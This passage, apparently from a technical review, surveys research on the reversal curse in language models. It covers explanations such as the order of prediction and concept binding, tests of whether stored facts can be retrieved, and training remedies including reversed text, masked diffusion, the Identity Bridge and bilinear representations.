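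Guo and colleagues contrast this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In those models, a lookup key forms at whichever entity is visible, subject or object. An edit that covered both directions raised reverse accuracy from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. But the method computes a separate value for each direction, so it still writes the fact twice.

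Grosse and colleagues found the same sensitivity to order in their influence estimates, and they suggest an explanation based on the network's layers. A network processes the words it has read from the bottom layers upwards, and it has to settle the details of the next word in the top layers. When it predicts "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", it represents the office in its lower layers and the man in its upper ones. If the training sentence starts with Washington, it represents the man in the lower layers and the office in the upper ones. Unless the layers share weights, the network must represent each entity once as something it has read and again as something it is about to write, and updating one representation does not directly change the other.

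This explanation is plausible for deep networks but incomplete, because the six-token table has no layers to separate and fails in the same way. Grosse and colleagues also warn that their method approximates how a model responds to small changes around its final weights, so it could miss a nonlinear process by which a network learns across word orders.

### The order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, place the cause in the training objective and treat the reversal curse as one case of a broader failure. The probability of a two-part text can be factorized, or split into a product, in two ways:

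P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

The two products are always equal for true probabilities, but they can differ for a trained model because left-to-right training fits only the factors in the first product. Suppose Barrington and the other two people are equally common in the training data, each with one description. Both products should then equal 1/3. After long training, the table model gives 1/3 × 1 in the trained order. In the other order, it gives 1/3 × 1/6, or 1/18, even if it is given the correct frequency of each description. A text of D tokens can be predicted in D! orders (24 for four tokens), and ordinary training uses one of them. Kitouni and colleagues use the term "factorization curse" for cases where a model's probability for a text depends on the order in which it predicts the parts.

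This account explains why repeating a name after some of the person's attributes did not help Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which never had to predict the name from the attributes alone. It also makes a less obvious prediction, that training on every text with its tokens reversed should not help. Reversing the Barrington sentence token by token puts "Barrington" before "Daphne", so the model learns to produce the surname first and then the first name. A question about the film's director needs the name in its normal order. Kitouni and colleagues tested this on made-up pairs of a key and a value, each several tokens long, and compared different training objectives by exact match:

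| Training objective | Value from key | Key from value |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-reversed copies added | 100% | 0% |
| Fill in hidden tokens, fixed share hidden | 21% | 22% |
| Fill in hidden tokens, share varying from none to all | 100% | 100% |

Training on reversed copies that kept each name's tokens in order solved the task. Hiding a fixed share of the tokens worked badly, even though the model had text on both sides to use. A long name is often only partly hidden, so the model rarely has to produce the whole name from the description. When the share varies, whole names are sometimes hidden, and the model learns to produce them.

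The gain was smaller on ordinary prose. The researchers trained models of 100 million parameters on Wikipedia passages in which one entity comes before another, then asked the models to name each entity when given the other. Models trained on next-token prediction scored 14% forwards and 4.3% backwards. Models trained with a varying share of tokens hidden scored 11% forwards and 7.9% backwards. The researchers suggest that the next-token models scored above zero backwards because some passages state the facts in the other order.

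Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the training objective more cleanly in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They finetuned GLM, which supports more than one training objective, on the invented celebrities from the reversal study. With next-token training, both the 2-billion and 10-billion-parameter versions scored 0% on reverse questions. When trained to fill in a hidden stretch of text instead, the smaller version scored 88% and the larger 74%. The layers were the same in both conditions, so separation by depth does not by itself prevent a network from learning both directions.

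The factorization argument still has a gap. The chain rule connects different ways of predicting the same text, but "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" is a different text from the training sentence. A model could learn to restore the name at the start of the original sentence and still fail to produce it at the end of a new one. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that this skill transfers, though the results for GLM show that it does.

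### One concept in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025) connect the reversal curse to the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a mind joins separate pieces of information into a single thing. A person has one idea of Daphne Barrington, whether she is the subject or the object of a sentence. They conjecture that the reversal curse occurs because a transformer fails to bind its representations of a concept in these two roles, and they give two reasons for this failure.

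One reason is inconsistency. The network may represent Barrington differently when it reads her name as a subject than when it predicts her name as an object, so what it learns about her in one role may be missing in the other. The other reason is entanglement. The representations of different concepts overlap, so learning about one disturbs others.

Wang and Sun first confirmed that ordinary transformers trained to predict surface text scored 0.0% on reversal. Neither changing the number of layers nor using the same token vectors for input and output made a difference. The second result is relevant to the argument of Grosse and colleagues because it shows that sharing these vectors is not enough to enable reversal.

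Wang and Sun then built a model designed to make representations consistent, based on the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) proposed by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A JEPA model predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the raw input. In their model, a recognition module turns each name into a concept vector, and a semantic module predicts the vector of the concept that should follow. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the correct concept's vector than to those of other concepts in the same batch of examples. The recognition module also produces these target vectors, so a concept has the same vector whether the model is reading it or predicting it.

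This design generalized substantially to reversed facts, while still predicting from left to right and without training on reversed copies of the tested facts. But consistency was not enough for full success. Performance fell as the network got deeper, which Wang and Sun attribute to entanglement. Widening the network, which gives concepts more room to be distinct, helped only a little. Replacing the last part of the recognition module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at once, helped much more.

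Two further comparisons support this reading. A standard recognition module with nearly as many effective parameters as the memory layer (61.1 million against 61.4 million) performed worse, so extra capacity probably doesn't explain the memory layer's advantage. Adding memory layers to an ordinary transformer did not produce reversal, which suggests that separating concepts helps only once their representations are consistent.

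Wang and Sun also argue that multi-step reasoning can depend on reversal. Suppose a model has learned that X equals 5, that Y equals 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. It can work out that 8 equals Z, but to use Z in the next step it must reverse this to "Z equals 8". In synthetic arithmetic problems with up to about 6,500 facts, a model of their design that had stored the facts in its weights outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given the facts in their prompts. The comparison favours their model, which was built for this kind of problem.

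The design required the researchers to tell the model where the concepts were, and its memory layer relies on each name standing for a single concept. Wang and Sun say this layer would hinder learning when several names refer to the same thing, as often happens in real text.

### Where the explanations differ

All these accounts, along with *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), agree that training on the forward sentence does not directly train the reverse prediction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested how much this matters using models that learn by restoring hidden tokens. On the invented celebrities, one model answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and another 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name, and so never required the models to predict it from the description.

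The accounts disagree about whether a model can learn the reverse without that direct practice. Kitouni and colleagues call the failure inherent in next-token prediction, but Wang and Sun's left-to-right design succeeded. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reports success with ordinary autoregressive training after changing only the data. Left-to-right prediction therefore seems to leave the reverse direction untrained but still learnable. Whether an update for one direction carries over to the other depends on what the two share inside the network. This is compatible with the proof by Zhu and colleagues, which applies to models where the two directions share almost nothing.

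Researchers also disagree about what counts as success inside a model. Wang and Sun argue that a model that has solved the problem holds one concept that serves both directions, and that training the reverse directly only sidestep​s the problem. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of such sidestepping. In their models that learned to answer reverse questions, the internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as though the model had stored two entries. A linear classifier also found no distinctive relation between these states, though the researchers note that it could have missed a more complex one. A model therefore does not need a unified concept to answer reverse questions. Such a concept might still help the model use a fact in ways it was not trained to, where a second entry for the reverse question would not help.

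None of the accounts fully explains why pretraining doesn't solve the problem. They describe what happens when a model trains on one sentence. But earlier training on many facts stated in both orders could in principle have shaped the network so that learning a fact in one order also improved its predictions in the other. The myopic-gradient sketch doesn't rule this out, and the proofs cover models too simple to test it.

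## When can a model use a trained fact in a form it was not trained on?

A model trained on the Barrington sentence may fail to name the film's director because its weights hold no link from the film to her, or because the question does not activate a link that is there. A different prompt may be enough to activate an existing link, but adding a missing one requires more or different training.

To test whether a model has stored a fact it fails to state, researchers can keep the weights fixed and change what the model reads or computes as it answers. If the model then answers correctly and the change carried no information about the answer, the weights must already have held the fact. A correct answer is weaker evidence if the change revealed part of it, because the model may have guessed the rest.

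Calderon and colleagues counted a Wikipedia fact as encoded if a model could complete the original passage, but as known only if the model could answer all four of their questions about it, two in each direction. The strongest models had encoded nearly every fact, yet when they had to answer immediately, they did not know 26% to 34% of the facts by this standard.

Increasing model size improved the storage of facts more than their recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a model had encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose to a peak of 40%. Part of this rise is expected, because a model that has encoded more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

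### Learning to retrieve before learning the fact

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on facts about invented countries and capitals. The copies' training differed only in the first stage. One copy saw 1,000 facts as plain statements, such as "The capital of A is B". The other saw the same facts as plain statements and also as a label with a value ("Capital of A: B"), a question, a dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, both copies trained on 1,000 new countries, in plain statements only.

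The researchers then tested 300 of the new countries with several prompts, including these:

| Prompt | Copy that began with statements only | Copy that began with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies were trained on the same sentences about these countries, so the gap must come from the first stage. The first copy still scored 0.0% on the list form, "- Capital of X:", after training four times as long on the new statements. Earlier practice helped even when it included no correct capitals. A model answered 63.9% of the list prompts after practice with capitals assigned to the wrong countries, and 90.0% after practice with currencies.

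The failure depended mainly on the last words of the prompt. The copy first trained only on statements scored 0.0% on "- Capital of X:" but 94.8% on "- Capital of X is". Jang and colleagues therefore replaced the network's internal state at the last token before the answer in a failing list prompt with the state from a working statement. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Using a state from a prompt about a different country still gave 95.1%. That state contained no information about the correct capital, so the weights must already have stored the capital.

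The internal state also matters while the model is learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the same plain statements but shifted this state towards the one that other forms produce. When tested without any shift, the model answered "The capital of X:" 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with a random shift of the same size. The same sentence can therefore leave a fact easy or hard to retrieve, depending on how the network processes the sentence during training.

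The skill that transferred was quite narrow. The list form differs from one of the practised forms only by a dash at the start. "X's capital is" shares no two adjacent tokens with any practised form, and practice raised its score only to 16.5%. Pretraining also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger open model, answered 60.3% of the list prompts without the extra forms. In the much larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested, rewording a question made no significant difference. Rewording is probably a smaller obstacle for a strong model using a fact from pretraining than for a small model trained on a fact in one sentence pattern.

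All these prompts give the country and ask for the capital, so the experiment does not test the reverse direction. Reversal is probably a harder problem, because training a model on inverse questions about some people in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies did not enable it to answer them about others. The model's failure on reversed facts therefore seems to involve more than unfamiliar question wording.

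### Starting the answer for the model

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models, with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On general-knowledge questions in English whose answers had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between 40% and 50% of each model's errors, except for the three weakest models, where it corrected between 20% and 40%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar proportion of them.

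The first token of an answer can reveal much of it, since the token may be a whole word such as a person's first name, so Sok and colleagues do not treat a corrected answer as proof that the model had stored the fact. As a control, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and to which the model assigned equal probability. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens. When they reasoned first, the models could also answer most of the corrected questions without a hint in at least some attempts. Both results suggest that many of these facts were in the weights.

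This is not much help in practice, because the hint comes from someone who has the answer. When the researchers had models try different first letters without the hint, accuracy improved little, and the models tended to choose their own wrong start.

### Multiple choice and recall from names

A multiple-choice question gives a larger hint because it includes the whole answer among the options. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, finetuned six chat models on the invented celebrities whose facts appeared in only one order. They then asked about each fact both openly and with four options. The results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 are typical:

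| What the question asks for | Name first in training: open question | Name first: four options | Description first in training: open question | Description first: four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description, given the name | 95.6% | 66.8% | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| The name, given the description | 2.2% | 70.3% | 91.0% | 27.8% |

The scores for open questions measure how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply. For multiple-choice questions, the scores measure accuracy, and random guessing would give 25%.

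On open questions, the models showed the usual reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, a model trained on sentences that put the name first could answer in both directions. A model trained on sentences that put the description first could not answer in either direction, even though it could name the person on open questions. For example, it could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" but could not pick Uriah Hawthorne from four options. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

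Lin and colleagues propose that models have a bias towards recalling facts from names. When they asked the finetuned models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name at least 70% of the time in every test. This works well if training put the name first, because the model can recall what each person in the options did and compare it with the question. But the model recalls nothing useful from the names if training put the description first. In one such case, the model wrote that Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and chose him over Hawthorne.

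The researchers also estimated that, in the network's middle and later layers, names influenced the choice more than descriptions did, whether the names appeared in the question or in the options.

This bias may come from pretraining text. In a sample of English Wikipedia sentences that mention a person by name, the name was the grammatical subject in 76.9%, according to a language model that classified them. To show that this causes the bias, researchers would have to pretrain models on text in which this proportion varies. The bias also appeared with invented books, where training had to put the title before the plot, and with names as long as the descriptions.

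Further training did little to fix this problem. Multiple-choice scores stayed near chance even after 20 passes through the description-first data instead of 3. Training on practice questions about some celebrities improved the answers about those celebrities but not about others.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the success with options that models do understand that A and B are the same, and that the reversal curse is a weakness in backward recall, but their own explanation supports a more modest conclusion. A model that checks each name against the question needs only the link from name to description that it learned in training. If that link worked both ways, training with the description first should have been just as useful.

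Lampinen and colleagues tested the same celebrities without including the four options in the prompt, and got a very different result. After finetuning on name-first sentences, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never ranked the right name highest, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Whatever the description, the model favoured names it had learned to produce at the end of other training sentences. The score therefore understates what the model learned, but the experiment provides no evidence of a link from description to name.

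### The same facts in the prompt

In that study, Lampinen and colleagues mainly compared finetuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting all or much of that dataset in its prompt. On the celebrity reversals, the model scored near zero after finetuning and close to 100% with the data in its prompt. The high score shows that the model can reverse such a sentence, but it is not evidence about what the weights store, because the prompt contains the fact.

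The researchers then tested other kinds of inference, using nonsense words. In the syllogism test, a training text might state that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, and the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Finetuning on the texts gave scores somewhat above chance, possibly because the model had learned to associate the words. Putting the texts in the prompt gave much higher scores.

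The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged in a hierarchy like that of real species. Its 2,200 short articles allowed tests of reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories. For a held-out category, the training data gave only its parent category, like being told that a wren is a bird and having to infer the rest. The model again did better overall with the data in its prompt than after finetuning, but the prompt hardly helped with held-out categories. The advantage also depends on the model. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on the syllogisms with the data in its prompt than after finetuning.

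Finetuning on this dataset, unlike the celebrity one, produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model can also reach the answer through related facts. Suppose the training data includes the statement that birds include eagles, and the test is whether eagles are a type of bird. If the training data also includes the fact that eagles have wings, the model can associate eagles with birds without reversing the original statement.

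Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested this explanation on small models trained from scratch. In one version of the hierarchy, related facts pointed strongly to the right answer. In the other, the wrong options came from the same branch as the right one and shared many of its properties. Models answered reversed questions fairly well in the first version and much worse in the second. A model may therefore seem to reverse a fact that belongs to a rich body of knowledge when it is instead inferring the answer from related facts. That can be useful, but it will not help the model tell which of two similar birds has a particular trait.

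The phrase "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When they later became hungry, they went straight to the food they had passed. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. In their view, training on a text teaches a model what it needs to predict that text, but not the other things that follow from it.

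The researchers propose giving the model the original training text again when it needs it. A standard model scored close to zero on 200 held-out reversals. Another model, which received the relevant training text in its prompt along with irrelevant texts, answered most of them correctly. It had to learn how to use such texts from training documents that stated a relation in both directions. When the researchers removed those documents, its accuracy was only about 12%.

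The researchers chose the relevant texts themselves, so they did not test whether a system could find them. For reversed facts, finding the text may be the easier part, because an ordinary text search for "A Journey Through Time" would find the Barrington sentence whether the title came at the start or the end.

A developer can also have a model draw the inferences before training instead of when a user asks a question. In the Gemini study, Lampinen and colleagues used two prompts to do this. In the first, they gave a model a single sentence and asked for rewordings and inferences, and the examples in the prompt included a reversed comparison. In the second, they gave it the whole dataset and asked what followed from one document when combined with the rest. They added the results to the finetuning data.

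This data augmentation brought performance on the celebrity reversals close to that of putting the data in the prompt. On the hierarchy of categories, it often did better than putting the data in the prompt. But the added text states many reversed facts outright, so the finetuned model is trained directly on that direction. The method gives the model more facts to store without making it better at using what it learned from a single sentence.

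### Reasoning before answering

Written reasoning can help without adding information from outside the model. Calderon and colleagues studied facts that reasoning models could not recall immediately. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had encoded, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not. This large difference is consistent with reasoning mostly helping models retrieve facts they have stored.

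*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning helps a model answer even simple questions. Each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of what the token means. Writing down related facts also makes the right answer easier to retrieve. But the model can invent false facts in its reasoning, and these made a wrong final answer more likely.

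In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a model to reason about facts it had learned. They first finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, then trained it on a few examples of reasoning written by another model that had been given the correct answers. Its instructions were to recall facts about whatever it was considering, and to guess and check when that failed. Finally, they trained Gemini with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers.

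The facts formed two separate hierarchies of nonsense categories, and the model practised reasoning about only one of them. Reasoning did much better than data augmentation on questions about the practised hierarchy that the model could answer by combining facts. On syllogisms, reasoning scored close to what the model achieved with the whole dataset in the prompt.

These gains carried over to the other hierarchy, which the model had been trained on only through ordinary finetuning. The augmented model did no better on that hierarchy than a model without augmentation. Chaudhry and colleagues see this as an advantage of reasoning, since augmentation has to cover each new set of facts. A developer could also augment the second hierarchy, with extra work, and the experiment does not show that this would fail.

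The researchers distinguished strict reversals from those that a model could also solve through another chain of facts. Reasoning worked well when such a chain existed, but on strict reversals it led to far lower scores than putting the data in the prompt did.

The invented celebrities test strict reversal, and the result was similar. An ordinary finetuned model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model got some names right, but rarely with only one attempt.

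In one success, the question described a free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model named more than twenty other people, including an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, recalled what each had done, and rejected them one by one. Eventually it came to Dominic Mullins, recalled that he was the diver, and gave his name. Every check ran from name to description, as in training, so the model answered the question without using a link from description to name.

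This search can fail at either step. The model sometimes recalled incorrectly what a person had done, and it could check a name only after producing it. To help it produce names, Chaudhry and colleagues had included training examples in which the model gave a random name from the dataset. It had only 120 names to try, whereas a model looking for the director of an obscure film would have many thousands and might never produce the right one without another clue.

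## Which changes to training remove the failure, and what do they teach the model?

A model trained on the Barrington sentence can learn to name the film's director if researchers change the training text or the training objective. Most remedies work because they train the model to predict the name from the film. A few produce correct reverse answers without that training, though so far only in small experiments. A model that needs separate training in each direction has learned less from the original sentence than one that can infer the second direction from the first, even if both score 100%.

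### Training on reversed text

One remedy adds a backwards copy of every training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, compared several ways of making the copy. The model reads the copies from left to right like any other text, so its design and objective stay the same. The first test used facts linking names made of code words, such as "a12 a64" and "b54 b42". Training stated half the facts in both orders and the rest in only one, and the test asked for the missing order. The table applies each method to the Barrington sentence and gives its score on the code names:

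| Copy added to training | The Barrington sentence in that form | Two-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% |
| Words reversed | Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne | 95.8% | 2.0% |
| Words reversed, names kept intact | A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington | 100% | 100% |
| Random stretches of up to five words reversed | Through Time / of A Journey / the director / Daphne Barrington is | 100% | 100% |

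In the last method, a special token (shown as a slash in the table) marks each cut, and the cuts fall in new places each time the model sees the text. Reversing the order of all the words also reverses the words within each name. The model can apparently learn to reverse a two-word name, but not a five-word one.

The method also worked on the invented celebrities. When training put the name first, ordinary finetuning left the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 unable to name anyone from a description. Adding reversed copies that kept names intact raised the score from 0% to 89.7%, and adding reversed copies that kept random stretches intact raised it to 99.0%. Recalling a description from a name, after training with the description first, was harder. The score rose from 4.0% to only 6.0% with names intact, but to 70.0% with random stretches of up to 25 tokens. Random stretches sometimes keep a long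 description together, which a name detector does not do.

Models still failed some reverse questions after training on reversed text. Adding reversed copies of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, with names left intact, let a model give a person's full name from all six attributes 99.0% of the time, up from 0%. Given only the birth date, it still scored 0%. The name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the attributes together, never from one alone.

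In pretraining, the method uses computing time that could have gone to new text. Golovneva and colleagues trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. They then gave each model a parent's name and allowed it ten attempts to name the celebrity child. The ordinary model succeeded 3.9% of the time. The best reverse-trained model, which kept names intact in 5% of its reversed text, succeeded 10.4% of the time. However, it averaged 47.6% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model. Reversing random stretches of text lowered the benchmark average less, to 48.8%, but raised the success rate only to 6.6%. The method makes more sense for a developer who has run out of text, because a model trained on the same trillion tokens in the forward direction only averaged 47.5% on the benchmarks.

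Training on reversed text can also teach a model to reverse statements that it shouldn't. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains like "Alice likes Bob, who likes Carol". A model that treats liking as mutual can't tell whether the answer to "Whom does Bob like?" is Alice or Carol. After training on unmarked reversed copies, a model made this error 44% of the time. Marking the copies with extra tokens removed the errors and raised accuracy to 100% in both directions.

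### Filling in hidden words

A masked language model learns to restore hidden tokens. For the Barrington sentence, one training example might be "___ ___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", where the model has to predict the name from the film. This kind of training let GLM answer most reverse questions about the invented celebrities.

It is less clear why this practice also helps when a question puts the film before the gap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation. A masked diffusion model is a masked model that can write whole texts by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. In a one-layer model of this kind, the film adds the following amount to the name's score at the gap:

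α(gap, film) × Y(name, film)

The first factor, α, is the attention weight from the gap to the film, which depends on their positions. The second factor, Y, is what the weights store about the name given the film, and it stays the same wherever the film appears. Training the model to fill the gap raises Y(name, film), and the reverse question uses the same Y with a different α. The paper proves that a small training step on Y also lowers the loss on the reverse question, to a first approximation.

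The result depends on keeping position out of Y. The researchers tested this by changing only how a one-layer model represents position. On ten-token texts, a model that mixed each token's position into its stored content answered 11.5% of reverse questions correctly. A model with RoPE, the method in most current language models, answered 43.1%, and one with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance, answered 99.8%. A one-layer next-token model scored 0%. These tests used meaningless symbols, and the paper does not address how a model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent".

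Larger models show a similar contrast. The same paper finetuned two masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), on parent–child facts stated in one direction. The two models answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly, while Qwen 3.5, a next-token model with 4 billion parameters, answered 3% or less. On T-REx, a more varied set of facts, LLaDA reached 81.5% and Dream 35.0%, compared with 0% for Qwen 3.5.

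However, masked diffusion does not reliably remove the failure. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and then on questions asking for the parent. The model named the parent 92% of the time and the child 46.7%. With companies and their chief executives, it named the executive 83.7% of the time but the company only 0.3%.

The training procedure may account for part of this failure. LLaDA first trained on the statements for three passes with random tokens hidden. It then trained for 50 passes on questions with only the answer hidden, so this longer stage never required it to produce the company. Changing the wording of those questions from "A's parent is whom?" to "A is whose child?" lowered the score for naming the child from 46.7% to 0.3%, although the earlier statements were the same. The low scores therefore don't show that LLaDA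 lacked the reverse link.

He and colleagues tried to improve the results by always hiding each name as a whole and adding two small sets of examples. One set stated 200 of the parent–child facts in both directions, and the other had LLaDA complete lines such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's ___". The score for naming the child rose only from 46.7% to 49.8%, and the score for naming the company from 0.3% to 2.9%. The first set covered 13% of the parent–child facts, so if the test included those facts, a three-point gain is no evidence that LLaDA learned to reverse the others.

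Masked training teaches the reverse direction slowly. Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 biographies, hiding anywhere from none to all of each text. The model eventually gave the full name from the birth date 68% of the time, a task on which reverse training had failed. It presumably succeeded because the masking sometimes hid every attribute except the birth date. But accuracy in this direction was still rising long after accuracy in the forward direction had reached 100%.

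### The Identity Bridge

The Identity Bridge adds statements that link a thing to itself. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* tested it on married couples. If the fact is that Alice's husband is Bob, the training data contains these lines:

| Training line | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
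| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

In the test, the model must name Bob's wife. For the Barrington sentence, the equivalent additions would be "The director of Daphne Barrington's film is Daphne Barrington" and "The title of 'A Journey Through Time' is 'A Journey Through Time'". A developer could write the line about Alice's husband without knowing who he is, so the line adds no information about the couple.

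The reason such empty statements can help lies in which solution gradient descent prefers. Many settings of the weights fit the training data, and in the one-layer model that the paper analyses, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This measure of a matrix's size is low when its rows resemble each other. For one couple, the main part of the calculation reduces to four scores:

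| Name read | Score for Alice | Score for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | s | 1 |
| Bob | r | s |

The forward fact requires the score of 1, the identity statements set s, and r is the reverse link. The nuclear norm of this table is

√(2s² + 1 + r² + 2|s² − r|)

Without identity statements, s is 0 and the expression becomes 1 + |r|. The data doesn't require a reverse link, so the smallest solution leaves it out, with r at 0. With identity statements, s has to be about 1. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, without the reverse link (r = 0), but only 2 with it (r = 1), because the two rows become identical.

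The paper proves, for any number of couples, that training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block of the weight matrix at zero, so Alice scores no higher than any other wife when the input names Bob. It also proves that adding the identity statements gives Alice the highest score. The proof fixes the attention weights and assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", so the model only has to apply the inverse relation to a new couple, not discover it.

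The effect was weaker in a pretrained model. The researchers finetuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples, and its reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 50%. A second task, with parents and children, gave a similar result. The plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" produced no correct reversals, although the theory treats it as equivalent. The model instead learned to copy, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

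Accuracy also depended on the length of the names. It was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but only about 10% with three-token names such as "Catalina", and many full names are longer than that. The method needs careful tuning of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

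### One record or two?

A model that answers in both directions might hold one record of the fact, or a separate record for each direction. If a correction replaced Barrington with another director, a model with one record would change its answers in both directions, while a model with two might change one answer and leave the other.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of either arrangement in two kinds of model. One was an ordinary masked model. The other trained on next tokens, but saw a copy of each text with tokens hidden just before the full version, as in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'. Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." To predict the name in the second sentence, it had to use the film in the first. At test time it got no such copy. Both methods produced correct reversals on four benchmarks, where plain next-token training scored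 near zero. On three of them, the researchers could also test what happened if the training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for:

| Benchmark | Masked model | Next-token model with masked copies | Either model, if that entity was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts made of arbitrary symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
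| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The need to train a model to produce the entity is therefore not limited to the celebrities. In a further test, the researchers trained a masked model on forward facts but hid only the first entity and the relation, never the second entity. The model then scored 0% when asked for the second entity in the forward direction, even though that entity had appeared in every training example.

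The successful models had learned more than a loose association between the two names. When the researchers put "glon" where "femp" belonged, as in "glon are more dangerous than ___", the models never answered "femp". The researchers concede that, judged by behaviour alone, this could count as the kind of generalization they sought.

They argue that the model stores a fact and its reverse as two separate records, based on two tests of its internal states. The first measured the distance between the states for a fact and its reverse. In the masked model, this distance, averaged over 20 facts, was about as large as the distance between unrelated facts. The second used a linear classifier to test whether the step from one state to the other has a recognizable direction, as the step from "king" to "queen" does in some word representations. The classifier couldn't distinguish this step from the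 step to some other facts.

These probes are weak evidence. The states come from the point where the model produces its answer, which is the film for one question and the name for the other, so they should differ even if both answers draw on the same record. The two analyses also conflict, since the distances suggest that the next-token model groups facts by their first entity, while the classifier suggests that the masked model does. Most importantly, neither probe changes one direction of a fact in the network to see whether the other changes too.

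The theory of masked diffusion gives a separate reason to expect two records, one for each direction of prediction, at least in one layer. The model uses the stored value Y(name, film) whenever it predicts the name from the film, whatever their order in the sentence. To predict the film from the name, it uses a different value, Y(film, name). Masked training raises both values because it sometimes hides the name and sometimes the film.

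Models that inferred the reverse direction provide stronger evidence for a single record. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained next-token models with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The training data included every relation for half the families. For the other half, it listed each parent's sons and daughters but not anyone's father or mother, which the models had to infer.

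All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but those trained with weight decay below 1.0 consistently failed on the withheld facts. Above 1.0, some models still failed and others were almost always right, depending on the random starting point.

The researchers then examined how the successful models represented relations. A bilinear representation scores a possible fact as

score = sᵀ M o

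where s and o are vectors for two people and M is a matrix for a relation such as "husband". Swapping the people and transposing M gives exactly the same score, so the matrix for "husband" also identifies wives. In a successful model, matrices fitted to the middle layers identified the right person more than 95% of the time, and their transposes worked for the inverse relations. In a model that failed, the same procedure found no such structure.

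Finally, Kim and colleagues edited facts directly by finetuning a single layer until the model named a new husband for a woman. They then asked the model who the new husband's wife was and who the father of the woman's children was. Both kinds of model learned the new husband, but the successful ones usually updated the related facts too, while the others almost never did. Across models, the fit of the bilinear structure accounted for 94% of the variation in how far the edits spread.

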